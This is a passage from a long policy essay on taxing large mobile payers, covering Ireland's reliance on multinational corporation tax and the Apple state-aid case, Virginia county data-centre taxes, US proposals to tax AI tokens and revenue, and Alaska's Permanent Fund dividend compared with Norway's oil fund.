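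Governments have spent much of the new money too. Net spending has grown by an average of 10% a year since 2022, according to the council's figures in The Irish Times' *Ifac accuses Government of ‘Jenga budgeting’ with spending increases* (2026). Without the part of corporation tax that the finance department considers a windfall, the budget would be €11 billion in deficit, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s economy increasingly built on shaky foundations* (2026). The warnings have had little effect because receipts have so far kept rising and been higher than forecast. A minister who had saved the money would have had to explain to voters why it wasn't being spent on their hospital.

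### Thirteen billion euros that Ireland did not want

In August 2016 the European Commission, which polices subsidies in the European Union, decided that Ireland had given Apple illegal state aid. Two Irish tax rulings had let Apple assign most of the profit on its European sales to a "head office" that had no staff or premises and owed tax nowhere. The Commission calculated that one subsidiary paid 0.005% tax on its European profits in 2014. It ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion, about €2,700 for each person in the country, plus interest.

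The government fought the order alongside Apple. The Dáil, the lower house of parliament, backed an appeal by 93 votes to 36. Ministers argued that companies had to be able to trust Irish tax rulings and that the Commission was intruding on a matter for national governments. They won at the EU's General Court in 2020 but lost the final appeal at the Court of Justice in September 2024. After opposing the order for eight years, the state received about €14 billion.

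Ireland's elected representatives supported the appeal by a wide margin, and they had a reasonable case that it served citizens as well as Apple. Apple employed thousands of people in Ireland, and other countries might have claimed part of the money. In 2024 three companies paid Ireland about as much tax as the €13 billion the Commission had ordered it to recover. If the appeal helped persuade such companies to stay, it may have been worth more than that sum, though nobody can know whether they would otherwise have left.

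The case shows that when a few companies pay so much tax, politicians can sincerely believe that protecting those companies is in the national interest. Ireland did something similar in 2021, when it held out against a global minimum tax on large companies until negotiators changed "at least 15%" to "15%". A country that relied mainly on taxing wages would have had less to lose from a higher rate.

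### When can a company threaten to go?

A company will put up with a tax bill of *T* as long as

*T* < *T*′ + *M* + *A*,

where *T*′ is the tax it would pay in the next best place, *M* is the cost of moving, and *A* is the extra profit before tax that it makes by staying. The right-hand side is the most a government can charge before the company leaves. This is Bates and Lien's argument about mobile wealth, applied to one large payer.

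Suppose a firm would owe 15 in tax elsewhere and earns the same profit in either place. If it can move by reassigning some patents at a cost of 2, the government can charge at most 17. If it would have to abandon buildings and cables worth 30, the government can charge up to 45. Ireland is closer to the first case, although its large factories and trained workers make leaving more expensive. Budget officials in Dublin therefore have to worry that companies will reorganise on paper. The Journal reports the council as saying that Ireland is a key part of these companies' structures, but "this may not always remain the case".

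Prince William County, next to Loudoun, is closer to the second. It used to tax data centres' computers at only $1.25 per $100 of value, according to Prince William County's *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022). It later raised the rate from $2.15 to $3.70 in a single year, and then to $4.15. Companies kept investing, and Prince William County (2025) expected them to continue. The latest budget raised the rate to $4.50 and cut the rate for homeowners, according to the *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* page of the Occoquan District's supervisor. At first the county was only catching up with Loudoun, so companies could not have saved much by moving next door. But its rate is now higher than Loudoun's, and its supervisors evidently think the companies will stay.

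The threat is stronger for data centres that have not been built yet, because *M* is close to zero for them. Loudoun needs new equipment every year, so it has to keep its terms attractive to firms that could put the next building in Ohio. This may be why county officials have defended the industry even when the state government stood to lose revenue. Virginia lets data centres buy equipment without paying sales tax. In 2026 the state senate proposed ending this exemption to recover $1.9 billion over two years. Rizer, a county employee, argued publicly that Virginia should keep the exemption because it had promised to do so until 2035. "What do you expect someone from Loudoun County to say?" asked Creigh Deeds, one of the state senators negotiating the budget. Loudoun also lobbied for an extension, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *Data Centers in Loudoun*.

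The industry had few votes but could offer the state money. According to SWVA Today, it twice proposed privately to pay up to $1.1 billion in new revenue over two years if the exemption ran for five more years. The chair of the senate's finance committee, Louise Lucas, refused. The compromise kept the exemption but taxed data centres' electricity at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, which could raise $1.2 billion over two years, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*. The head of Loudoun's chamber of commerce still warned that the tax sent "a troubling message" to other employers (Howard, *Virginia Should Not Balance Its Budget on One Industry*).

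I would not call this capture, because the industry ended up paying much more than before. But it was able to propose a price for its tax break in private, which ordinary taxpayers cannot do.

### Votes, other taxes and savings

Politicians in Ireland and Loudoun who wanted to keep their seats have so far used the taxes companies pay for schools, public services and tax cuts, largely because companies cannot vote. Elections give politicians much less reason to save the money, and residents who have become used to low taxes may defend the industry that pays for them.

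Elections also help residents correct tax rules that favour the industry by accident. In 2023 Loudoun still taxed cars and computers at the same rate, so a small tax cut meant for drivers saved them about $2.6 million and data centres about $6.8 million, according to the Loudoun County Preservation and Conservation Coalition's *Finance Work Group Report on County Budget* (2023). The county has since separated the rates, cutting the tax on cars to $3.09 per $100 while keeping the tax on computers at $4.15.

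Other taxes give both governments a reason to care about their residents' prosperity. Most of Loudoun's revenue comes from sources other than data centres, and Ireland's workers and shoppers pay income tax, social insurance and VAT. But these taxes protect Ireland less than they appear to, because multinationals also employ many of its best-paid workers. Multinationals in three sectors account for almost €3 in every €10 of Irish tax and social insurance, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s reliance on multinationals extends ‘far beyond’ corporation tax, warns watchdog* (2026). If one of these companies left, the taxes its employees pay could go too.

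Savings can make a company's threat to leave less frightening, because they give the government time to find other revenue. Under a 2024 law, Ireland is supposed to put 0.8% of GDP into a long-term fund each year until 2035. But the government plans to save only 13% of corporation tax between 2026 and 2030, and the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council wants it to save more. Norway puts all its net oil revenue into its fund and aims to spend only the expected return. Ireland is spending most of its windfall on commitments, such as salaries, that will continue after the windfall ends, which makes it harder for future ministers to refuse what the largest taxpayers ask for.

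### Permission to build

Residents also have power that does not depend on paying tax. A data centre needs land, electricity, water and permits, and local people can often obstruct access to at least one of these. They may therefore be able to bargain with AI companies even if they no longer have wage taxes to withhold from the government.

For years, developers could build data centres on much of Loudoun's land "by right", meaning without a vote by the county board. The board ended this in March 2025, so new projects now need its approval after a public hearing. But by then residents had little left to decide. A year later the county had 53 million square feet of data centres and another 44 million under development, and Rizer said "we're about done" because suitable sites were running out.

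In Prince William County, residents sued over the Digital Gateway, a huge data-centre complex planned beside a Civil War battlefield. A judge voided its zoning approval in August 2025 because the county had not advertised the hearing properly. Across the country, companies cancelled at least 25 data-centre projects that year, according to The American Prospect's *Take This Data Center and Shove It* (2026).

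Voters elsewhere have started to demand the right to decide on data centres. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a measure on the November 2026 ballot proposed requiring the city to get voters' approval for any project costing over $450 million on a former car factory site, according to Ballotpedia. A developer wanted to build an $8 billion data-centre campus there. In April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures on data centres in four states, and MultiState, which tracks state legislation, expected more to follow. In a Gallup survey that SWVA Today cites, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their communities.

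Unlike a taxpayer's power, this kind is greatest before construction, when a town can refuse the project or set conditions on noise, water and who pays for new power lines. Once the data centre is running, the town can no longer keep it out, but leaving would be expensive for the owner, so the county can raise its taxes, as Prince William did. A town that uses both stages well could get good terms.

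A town's power to refuse a data centre also covers only one site, and the company may have others. If Janesville refuses, a town in another state can accept, and the two have no way to agree on common terms. Refusals would have to be very widespread to slow the whole industry. Even then, they would give people a say over where data centres go, but only indirect influence over how a national government spends the tax revenue from them. A government that depends on that revenue would also have a strong reason to take the decision away from towns.

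Loudoun's residents face a milder version of that conflict in the county budget. Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired science teacher, told Marketplace at a county open house that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop the data centres. The lower tax rate now saves the owner of a typical home more than twice that amount.

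## American proposals to tax AI tokens, chips and companies

Loudoun County can tax only the land, buildings and computers within its borders. Several members of Congress want the federal government to tax what such computers produce. AI language models read and write text in tokens, each about as long as a short word, and many customers pay AI companies by the token. A token tax would add to that price.

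### The bill in Congress

Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 6 August 2026 with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. Ro Khanna joined them two weeks later. The House referred the bill to its education and tax-writing committees, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). The House has not voted on it.

Each year, companies that develop or sell large AI models would owe whichever of these is larger:

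- 2% of the market value of the tokens their models process
- 3% of their revenue from AI services, including some sales to related companies

The rates and most of the details below come from PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary on a website that tracks legislation. The token amount is larger when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the revenue. This could happen at a company that offers its chatbot for free and earns money from advertising. If its tokens would sell for $10 billion but it takes in $4 billion from AI services, it owes $200 million instead of $120 million.

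Both rates rise if unemployment goes above 5%, counting people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, argue that any fixed policy on AI is fragile because nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more productive. A rate tied to unemployment partly avoids this problem, but unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, which AI may not have caused.

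All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which shares its initials with the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s. It would give grants to states, towns, tribes, schools and charities to hire people for work such as child care, building homes and local news. Each job would have to come with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, and a human would have to perform its main duties.

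The tax would raise much less than taxes on wages do. To supply a tenth of federal revenue at a rate of 3%, AI companies would need about $17.5 trillion of taxable revenue a year, more than half the size of today's American economy. The tax could fund a jobs programme, but Congress would have to set the rate many times higher to replace payroll taxes.

### Other ways to tax AI

*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes several alternatives to Casar's bill. Senator Ron Wyden wants a new excise tax and less generous tax treatment for data centres, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use. Senator Bernie Sanders would require OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to make a one-time transfer of half their shares to a public fund.

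Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested a 3% levy on revenue from AI models. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has proposed a 10% surcharge on tokens to help displaced workers.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, lists the options. Ten would tax data centres, and ten would tax AI companies and their products. The rest would tax chips, data or employers who automate, or are general reforms such as a VAT. Ramzanali publicly supports Casar's bill, but the paper does not recommend one option over the others. Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur also reviewed the proposals that month in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026).

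The main kinds differ in who hands over the money, who probably bears the cost and how companies could pay less.

| Tax on | Who hands it over | Who probably bears it | How companies could pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | AI companies | People and businesses that use AI, and those businesses' customers | Run a free model on their own computers |
| Chips and computing | Data centre operators, chip importers | AI companies and their users, perhaps chip makers | Build abroad or compute more efficiently |
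| AI revenue | AI companies | Mostly the same people as a token tax | Bundle AI with other products and price it low |
| Windfall profits | The most profitable AI companies | Their shareholders | Report the profit abroad |
| Jobs lost to automation | Employers | Owners, customers and remaining workers | Never hire people in the first place |

### How each tax would work

The company that hands over a tax rarely bears all of it. Suppose buyers purchase *b*% less when the price rises by 1%, and sellers supply *s*% less when they receive 1% less. In a competitive market, buyers bear

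*s* / (*s* + *b*)

of a small tax. If *s* is 3 and *b* is 1, buyers bear three quarters of it. AI companies that already sell close to cost would have to pass on most of a token tax, and the businesses that use their models would try to pass it on again. As Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, the cost could spread across the whole economy.

A fixed tax per token would not work for long. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports the writer Dave Friedman's objection that the price of a token has fallen roughly two-hundred-fold a year. A tax of $1 per million tokens is 10% of the price when a million tokens cost $10, but twenty times the price when they cost 5 cents. Casar's bill avoids this problem by charging a percentage of the price. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) also proposes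 a percentage tax.

A token tax charged as a percentage of the price is much like a sales tax on AI, and the number of tokens matters mainly where nobody pays for them. Companies can manipulate that number because they write the software that divides text into tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud computing companies check the count. If that failed, the government could charge a standard amount for each type of model, as Norway has done to stop oil companies underreporting, or send auditors to inspect the model. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only inspection would work at present, and AI companies would resist it to protect their secrets.

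A business can also download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run, and use it on its own machines. Nobody sells the business any tokens, so there is no sale to tax. Under Casar's proposal, the business would owe the tax itself if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). It would be hard to prove that a company had reduced these costs if it grew without hiring anyone.

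Chips are easier to find than software, and fewer companies import them. But revenue from a tax on computing falls as engineers make models more efficient. If a model needs half as many calculations to write a piece of computer code, a tax on calculations raises half as much from it, even though the code is worth just as much to the customer. Taxing the computing used to train models also discourages companies from improving them.

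A revenue tax applies even to companies that make no profit. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they lose money, but would immediately owe a 3% levy on revenue. The same levy would take 30% of the profit of a company with a 10% margin. It could also tax the same AI twice. If a start-up buys $60 of tokens and sells a service built on them for $100, a 3% tax on the revenue of both the token seller and the start-up comes to $4.80, nearly 5% of the final price.

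A windfall profits tax falls only on what a company earns beyond the return its investors need. Suppose investors put in $100 billion, need $10 billion a year and get $25 billion. A 50% tax on the extra $15 billion leaves them with $17.5 billion, so the investment was still worth making. But AI investors accept a high risk of losing everything because they might make a fortune, so taxing only the winners could deter some investors. Gordon and Patel add that today's tax system is bad at capturing windfalls, and that it may be years before the tax raises much revenue.

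Taxes on AI may struggle to replace payroll taxes, because AI may be much cheaper than the worker it replaces. Payroll taxes on a $60,000 salary come to $9,180, half from the employer and half from the worker. If an AI service does the job for $6,000, Weinberg's 10% surcharge raises $600. The rest of the savings goes to the employer as profit or to customers as lower prices. Gordon and Patel would therefore tax all income from capital more effectively instead of singling out AI. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that usually favours lower taxes, also opposes taxes designed for extreme AI scenarios and prefers to tax consumption.

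Every tax on AI use also involves a choice between raising money and slowing AI down. A tax that raises a lot of money has probably not slowed AI down much, because revenue falls when companies use less AI.

### AI that people buy and AI that businesses use

In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood say a good AI tax has to separate services for final consumers from investment in production. A household's chatbot subscription is consumption, so they would tax it early, like anything else people buy. They would leave the same model untaxed at this stage when a factory uses it for production.

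Their reason is that a tax on businesses' use of AI can make a company choose a worse way of working. Suppose a hospital can have scans read by AI for $100 or by another method for $105. A 10% tax raises the price of AI to $110, so the hospital switches to the other method, which wastes $5 and raises no AI tax. If the government taxes the patient's bill instead, the hospital keeps using the cheaper method.

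Irwin and colleagues follow this advice and would exempt AI that one business sells to another. But they also want a token tax to remove the tax advantage that machines have over workers, and the exemption would defeat most of that aim. A bank that replaced its call centre staff with AI would stop paying payroll tax on them and, as a business customer, would pay no token tax. Casar's bill would tax business use, so the bank would pay, but this risks the waste that Korinek and Lockwood describe.

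Korinek and Lockwood would tax productive AI only in the later stage they describe, when AI systems use most of the economy's output themselves. The government would then have to decide how much AI capital to take in tax and how much to leave to grow. For example, if AI capital worth 100 grew by 20% a year before tax, taking 20 at the end of the year would leave it at 100, while taking less would let it grow.

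| | Revenue in year 1 | Year 11 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government takes 5% of the capital each year | 6 | 22 | 72 |
| Government takes 15% of the capital each year | 18 | 22 | 26 |

To collect the most revenue over twenty years, a government has to accept less at first and leave most of what machines produce untaxed, but it gains nothing by taxing its people as lightly.

### Two models of when and where to tax

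Wossnig uses a simulation to examine which taxes a country can use when it imports its AI, as Britain does from American companies. Automation moves income from workers to owners, and British businesses pay the foreign owner of the AI a licence fee, which the main version of the model sets at an eighth of output. Corporate taxes, robot taxes and taxes on computing mostly miss that fee, but it can be taxed through a levy on the AI company's revenue from British customers or a tax on the fee as it leaves the country.

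The difference comes from where each tax applies. If British businesses pay £100 for AI, including £30 for computing, and 40% of that computing takes place in Britain, a 10% tax on computing in Britain raises £1.20. A 10% levy on what British customers pay raises £10, and would still raise £10 if the AI provider moved every server to Ireland. Wossnig counts token taxes among those that largely fail to reach the fee customers pay, but the version Irwin and colleagues propose would apply where the customer is billed, so it seems closer to the levy.

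The result depends on strong assumptions, including that the economy always runs at full capacity. The fee could also grow to a quarter of output or more as AI takes over more entire jobs. Politics could matter as much. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies in this way, so a government that relied on such a levy would have to care a great deal about its relations with the US government.

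The second model, from *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), is about timing. It divides workers into cognitive and manual. In the model, the government wants to help the lower-paid group, but a better-paid worker can deliberately earn less and collect the same help. The smaller the gap in hourly pay, the less tempting this is.

As long as cognitive workers earn more than manual workers, AI narrows the pay gap by competing with cognitive workers, so the government should subsidise it. Once AI has pushed cognitive workers' wages down so far that they start to consider manual jobs, more AI makes the problem worse, and the government should tax it. A universal basic income does not change either result.

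By that test, most rich countries should probably not tax AI yet, because their office workers still tend to earn more than manual workers. But the model gives no tax rates. It also assumes a government that has no interests of its own and looks after everyone equally, whether or not it needs their money, so the model doesn't show what would keep a real government doing the same.

### Would the government still need its people?

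Irwin and colleagues want countries to pass token taxes "preemptively before governments lose all incentives to do so". They also accept the rentier argument that a state living on revenue from AI has less reason to look after its people. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a token tax is itself revenue from AI. Governments are unlikely to lose interest in a new source of money, but they could lose the incentive to spend it on their people, so countries should secure people's claim on the revenue early.

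The paper also overstates the rentier argument by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman has greatly reduced child deaths, which shows that a government funded by oil can still look after its people, but such a government can also choose not to.

Even existing taxes may not give a government much financial interest in jobs. Gordon and Patel describe a study by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner of how AI could affect American federal debt. In every scenario, AI leaves the debt lower than currently projected, and the reduction is largest when workers lose their jobs and the gains go to the rich. But in the European model of Bastani and colleagues, the shift of income from wages to capital widens deficits, so the effect on government finances may depend on how heavily a country taxes wages.

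Casar's sliding rate could weaken the incentive a little further, because the tax would bring in more per dollar of AI sales when more people were out of work. The bill guards against this by earmarking all the revenue for hiring people. Earmarking would also give groups such as towns, charities and the workers a reason to defend the spending. But Congress could cut its other job programmes by the same amount, or change the law. And a nursery whose grant came from AI sales would have a reason to oppose limits on AI, much as Loudoun's homeowners have a reason to protect data centres.

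The tax could also appear on every household's bill. The games in Uganda suggest that people would watch the government more closely if they saw the tax. They could also refuse to pay it by cancelling a subscription, which is much easier than giving up food. But the tax would raise little money. If 100 million American households each paid $20 a month for AI, a 10% tax would raise $2.4 billion a year. Even if they all cancelled at once, the federal government would lose less than 0.05% of its revenue.

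Taxing only final use would tie revenue more closely to people. Suppose AI companies sell $900 million of services to businesses and $100 million to households, and households then halve their spending on AI. A 10% tax on all sales would at first lose 5% of its revenue, while a 10% tax on household purchases would lose half. The household tax gives the government a much stronger reason, per dollar raised, to keep households prosperous, but it raises only a tenth as much. As with VAT, that reason disappears if households buy AI with transfers.

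A tax on users in the country is harder to avoid than a tax on profits or servers, because a company can escape it only by giving up its customers there. A government with a large market therefore has less to fear when a company threatens to leave, but the tax does nothing to make the government depend on its people.

The jobs in Casar's bill might do more for people's bargaining power than any change to the tax. A child care worker whose wages come from a grant can go on strike, and parents would notice the same day, whereas someone who lives on a transfer has no work to withhold. Workers would have that power only while Congress kept funding the jobs and requiring humans to do them.

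## Alaska's public fund and its yearly payment to residents

A tax on AI companies brings in money that politicians can spend as they like. Other proposals would pay every resident a citizens' dividend, an equal payment from the returns on publicly owned assets. Alaska has paid one every year since 1982 from a fund it built with oil money. The payment made Alaskans fiercely protective of the fund, but it did not make the state government depend on them for revenue, as their income tax had.

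### Half of a governor's plan

In 1969 Alaska sold drilling rights around Prudhoe Bay, on its Arctic coast, for $900 million, three times its annual budget. Marks (2017) writes in *The Opportunity Costs of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* that the state soon spent it all and many people felt they had little to show for it. Persily (2026) recounts in *Permanent Fund Has Been Permanent for 50 Years* how public anger about this helped create the Permanent Fund. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar mineral income into the fund. The state can invest that money but can spend only the earnings.

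Jay Hammond, the governor from 1974 to 1982, wanted to share the fund's earnings with residents and also keep the state income tax, which took between 3% and 14.5% of their income. Wohlforth (2019), in *The top of the waterfall, 1980*, writes that Hammond expected people who only received benefits from the state to stop feeling responsible for it, and thought a tax would be very hard to bring back once repealed. He wanted to give the oil wealth away and then "claw it back" in taxes, but only to pay for what the public wanted.

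In 1980 Hammond got a version of this plan through the legislature by threatening to veto members' local projects. Long-standing residents would receive larger dividends and pay less tax than newcomers. The tax half lasted only months. That September the legislature repealed the individual income tax, and Hammond signed the Alaska Legislature's *An Act Relating to taxes* (1980). No other state had repealed one as of 2020, according to *Talking Taxes in Alaska* (Davis, 2020).

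In 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled that Alaska could not pay people more for having lived there longer. Groh (2019), who worked on the backup bill, writes in *What were the original arguments for the Permanent Fund dividend?* that legislators had it ready. The bill gave every eligible resident, including children, the same amount, and the first payment was $1,000.

The law also set a formula for later payments. If *E* is the fund's total net income over the past five years and *N* is the number of people who qualify, each person receives

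0.5 × 0.21 × *E* / *N*.

Taking 21% of the fund's income over five years gives slightly more than an average year's income, and half of that goes to residents. If the fund earned $20 billion over five years and 600,000 people qualified, each would get $3,500.

### The vote of 1999 and the cut of 2016

Hammond hoped the dividend would create "a militant ring of dividend recipients" who would stop politicians from raiding the fund, and it did. When oil revenue fell in the 1990s, the legislature asked voters whether to use some of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget. Under the Alaska Legislature's *An Act Relating to income of the Alaska Permanent Fund* (1999), residents would in return receive at least $1,700 in each of the next two years and about $1,340 after that, and the plan included no income tax.

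The governor and most legislators supported the 1999 plan to tap the fund, according to Deseret News' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*. Voters rejected it by 153,996 to 30,994, or 83% to 17%, according to Ballotpedia's *1999 ballot measures*. The vote was advisory, and the legislature already had the legal right to spend the fund's earnings, but it did not use them to run the government for nearly two decades. Alaskans had no state income tax to withhold, but their votes and their expectation of a cheque every autumn were enough to keep politicians from spending billions of dollars.

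Their success depended on the state having other money. The price of oil fell from $113 a barrel in 2013 to $39 in 2017, and the state spent most of a separate savings account to cover its deficits. Governor Bill Walker proposed bringing back the income tax, according to ITEP, an American tax research institute, but the legislature did not pass it. In 2016 Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, reducing it from $1,362 million to $696 million, and each resident received $1,022.

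State senator Bill Wielechowski sued with two former legislators, one of whom, Clem Tillion, had helped Hammond pass the 1980 plan as senate president. They argued that the 1976 amendment let the legislature permanently commit the fund's earnings to dividends, without the possibility of a veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* in 2017. Alaska's constitution forbids legislators from reserving revenue for one purpose in advance, because its drafters wanted them to compare all spending every year. The court found that the amendment made an exception only for oil money going into the fund, so the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

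The formula is still in the law, but politicians have stopped following it and now set the amount themselves, according to Fortune (2025).

### What Alaskans defended and what they let go

The fund's earnings are now the main source of money for the state's general budget, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaskan's Guide to the Permanent Fund* (2020). By 2026 the fund had grown to $91.9 billion. It sent the state $3.8 billion that year, about two thirds of the revenue legislators can spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

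Residents got $1,000 each in 2026, plus $200 to help with energy costs. Nearly 600,000 people qualified, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The $1,000 dividend therefore cost about $600 million, roughly a sixth of what the fund sent the state.

Legislators had argued about the size of the dividend all spring. A House committee proposed about $3,800 per person, which would have used nearly half of the state's $3 billion reserve (KMXT, *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices*, 2026). The full House then voted 21 to 19 for a budget with a $1,500 dividend (KTOO, *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend*, 2026). That budget also gave schools an extra $158 million for one year (Smith, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*, 2026). Raising the dividend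 from $1,000 to $1,500 would have cost about $300 million, nearly twice the extra school funding.

Legislators chose the Senate's $1,000 dividend and used unexpected oil revenue to pay for the other $200, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*. A war had pushed up oil prices, and schools also got $115 million from the windfall, according to Smith's *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus* (2026). The year before, when the state expected less oil money, legislators had cut services significantly and kept a $1,000 dividend, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Legislature finalizes $1,000 PFD, vote expected as soon as Tuesday* (2025).

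Each year legislators thus divide the money between dividends and services. An income tax could pay for more of both, but Alaska has none, and it has no state sales tax either. It is the only state where some residents pay no state or local income, sales or property tax, according to the Tax Foundation's *Navigating Alaska's Fiscal Crisis*.

Cutting the dividend is a kind of tax, and it takes the largest share of income from the poor. If the state raises $8,000 from two families of four by cutting each person's dividend by $1,000, each family loses $4,000, whatever its income.

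| | Family earning $40,000 | Family earning $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend cut of $1,000 a person | loses $4,000, or 10% of earnings | loses $4,000, or 1% of earnings |
| Flat income tax that raises as much | pays $727, or 1.8% | pays $7,273, or 1.8% |

Workers who fly in from other states lose nothing when the dividend falls, but they would pay a state income tax. Keithley (2026), who campaigns for larger dividends, makes a strong argument in the column *The fiscal amendment* that dividend cuts protect high earners, oil companies and these out-of-state workers from paying for the government. Marks cites research by Berman and Reamey showing that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty.

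Repealing the income tax also removed most of the state's financial interest in its workers. Suppose 1,000 families of four move to Alaska and each family earns $80,000. A 3% income tax would bring in $2.4 million a year. Without it, the state collects almost nothing from their wages, and once they qualify for a dividend of $1,000 each, it must pay them $4 million a year, in addition to the cost of any new classrooms. Hammond had feared that a state dependent on a fixed stock of oil would come to see new residents as an expense.

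He also feared that people would watch state spending less carefully, and both Marks and Wohlforth think they did. The budget tripled between 2005 and 2013 as oil prices rose. Governments with plenty of tax revenue also overspend in booms, so the lack of an income tax may not be the cause. But Alaskans have clearly watched the dividend more closely than the rest of the budget. Some Alaskans believe they own it. Kevin McCabe, a state legislator, writes in *How does the PFD belong to you?*, "It is the people's money." Wohlforth (2016), in *Who owns Alaska*, replies that the oil also belongs to future Alaskans, and that nobody's right to a dividend comes before schools, health care and public safety.

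### Norway kept its taxes

Unlike Alaska, Norway doesn't pay its residents a yearly cheque from its oil fund. Parliament set up the fund in 1990, and it received its first deposit in 1996. The government now aims to take out no more than 3% of the fund a year. Marks points out that Norway could save all its net oil income because it kept its income tax and VAT when the oil money arrived. Alaska's fund holds about $124,000 per inhabitant, and Norway's holds more than twice that.

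Marks calculates that Alaska's fund would have held $135 billion in 2017, instead of $55 billion, if the state had never paid a dividend. This assumes that politicians would have left the money alone, as Norway's did. The Canadian province of Alberta also started an oil fund in 1976 and paid no regular dividend. The province had no strict rule for deposits and put some of the fund into local projects and loans. The fund went many years without growing. Hammond's worry about politicians was therefore reasonable, although Norway avoided the problem without a dividend.

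Norway's older institutions deserve much of the credit for its honest government. The country had a constitution from 1814 and a parliament that could remove governments from 1884, long before it found oil in 1969. Alaska became a state only in 1959, and by Wohlforth's account, more than half of its people in the early 1970s had arrived within the previous five years. A young population that might soon move away has less reason to save for the future.

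But older institutions cannot fully explain why Norway saved more per person than Alaska and Alberta, which also had elections, courts and a free press before their oil booms. Norway's taxes made the saving possible. They also mean that its government loses money when Norwegians lose their jobs, which is no longer true of Alaska's government. Norway may have kept those taxes because its people already trusted the state to spend the money well, so the institutions and the taxes probably supported each other.

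The comparison has limits. Norway has to pay for its own army and pensions, while Alaskans pay federal income tax and the federal government provides both. Norway's restraint has also weakened as its fund has grown, since a 3% withdrawal now covers more than a fifth of government spending.

A government can manage a fund well without answering to its people. Abu Dhabi and Qatar have large and growing funds, but their citizens cannot vote out their rulers.

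### Handing out the money and taxing it back

Several economists have proposed similar plans to Hammond's for poor countries with oil. In 2006 Martin Sandbu suggested "natural wealth accounts", into which the government would pay each citizen an equal share of the country's resource income. It would then tax the accounts to fund public services, so citizens would see their full share before the tax was taken out. Sandbu expected the sense of loss, which Martin's games in Uganda later tested, to make people demand more from the government even if it took back most of the money.

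Shantayanan Devarajan and three co-authors made a similar proposal in 2011. They acknowledged that collecting taxes costs money, but argued that closer scrutiny could save more than that. A simple version of the trade-off assumes that the government taxes back everything it pays out. If it used to waste a share *w* of its budget, now wastes a smaller share *v*, and loses a share *c* to the cost of paying and collecting, people get more in services if

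(1 − *c*) × (1 − *v*) > 1 − *w*.

If the government wasted 40% of the money before the scheme, and the scheme costs 10% of the money, waste must fall below a third of what remains for the scheme to be worth it. The experiments on tax and scrutiny do not show whether people's attention would reduce waste by that much. If citizens keep part of the money, a smaller reduction is enough, because the government cannot waste that part.

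Todd Moss promoted the idea as "Oil to Cash" at the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington. In his version, a government would make regular, equal payments to all citizens and tax those payments like other income. The government would then have to build a tax office with records of its citizens, which many oil states have never needed.

Alexandra Gillies objected in 2010 that rulers use oil money to reward supporters and stay in power, so those who misuse it most have the least reason to give it away. Alaska adopted its dividend because voters had elected a governor who wanted one and could veto other politicians' projects. Even there, the legislature kept the payment but dropped the tax.

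Other governments have also paid cash to their citizens. Politicians may do this when it helps them, but they rarely benefit from collecting the money back. In 2010 Iran began paying almost every citizen 455,000 rials a month to prevent anger over its cuts to fuel and bread subsidies. It did not tax the payments back, and inflation soon took most of their value. In Mongolia the two main parties competed to promise cash from mining before the 2008 election, and the government ended its universal payments in 2012.

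Alaska's experience gives some support to Sandbu's argument about loss. Most Alaskans never owned an oil well or paid into the fund, yet they came to regard the dividend as theirs and defended it at the polls and in court. But they mostly defended the payment itself, and a tax might have made them pay more attention to what the state did with the rest of the money.

### A payment or a property right

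The dividend is at risk every year because residents own neither the fund nor any fixed part of its income. Writing the payment into the constitution would make it harder to cut. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, whom Alaskans elected in November 2026 as their first Democratic governor in more than two decades, plans to propose an amendment on the fund. He would consider a constitutional dividend as part of a deal that also raised new revenue, according to Keithley. He has long thought that Alaska will need a tax on its general population, and called it "basically inevitable" in a 2020 interview that Keithley quotes in *Does "Pro-Math" mean "Pro-Wealthy"?* (2026)

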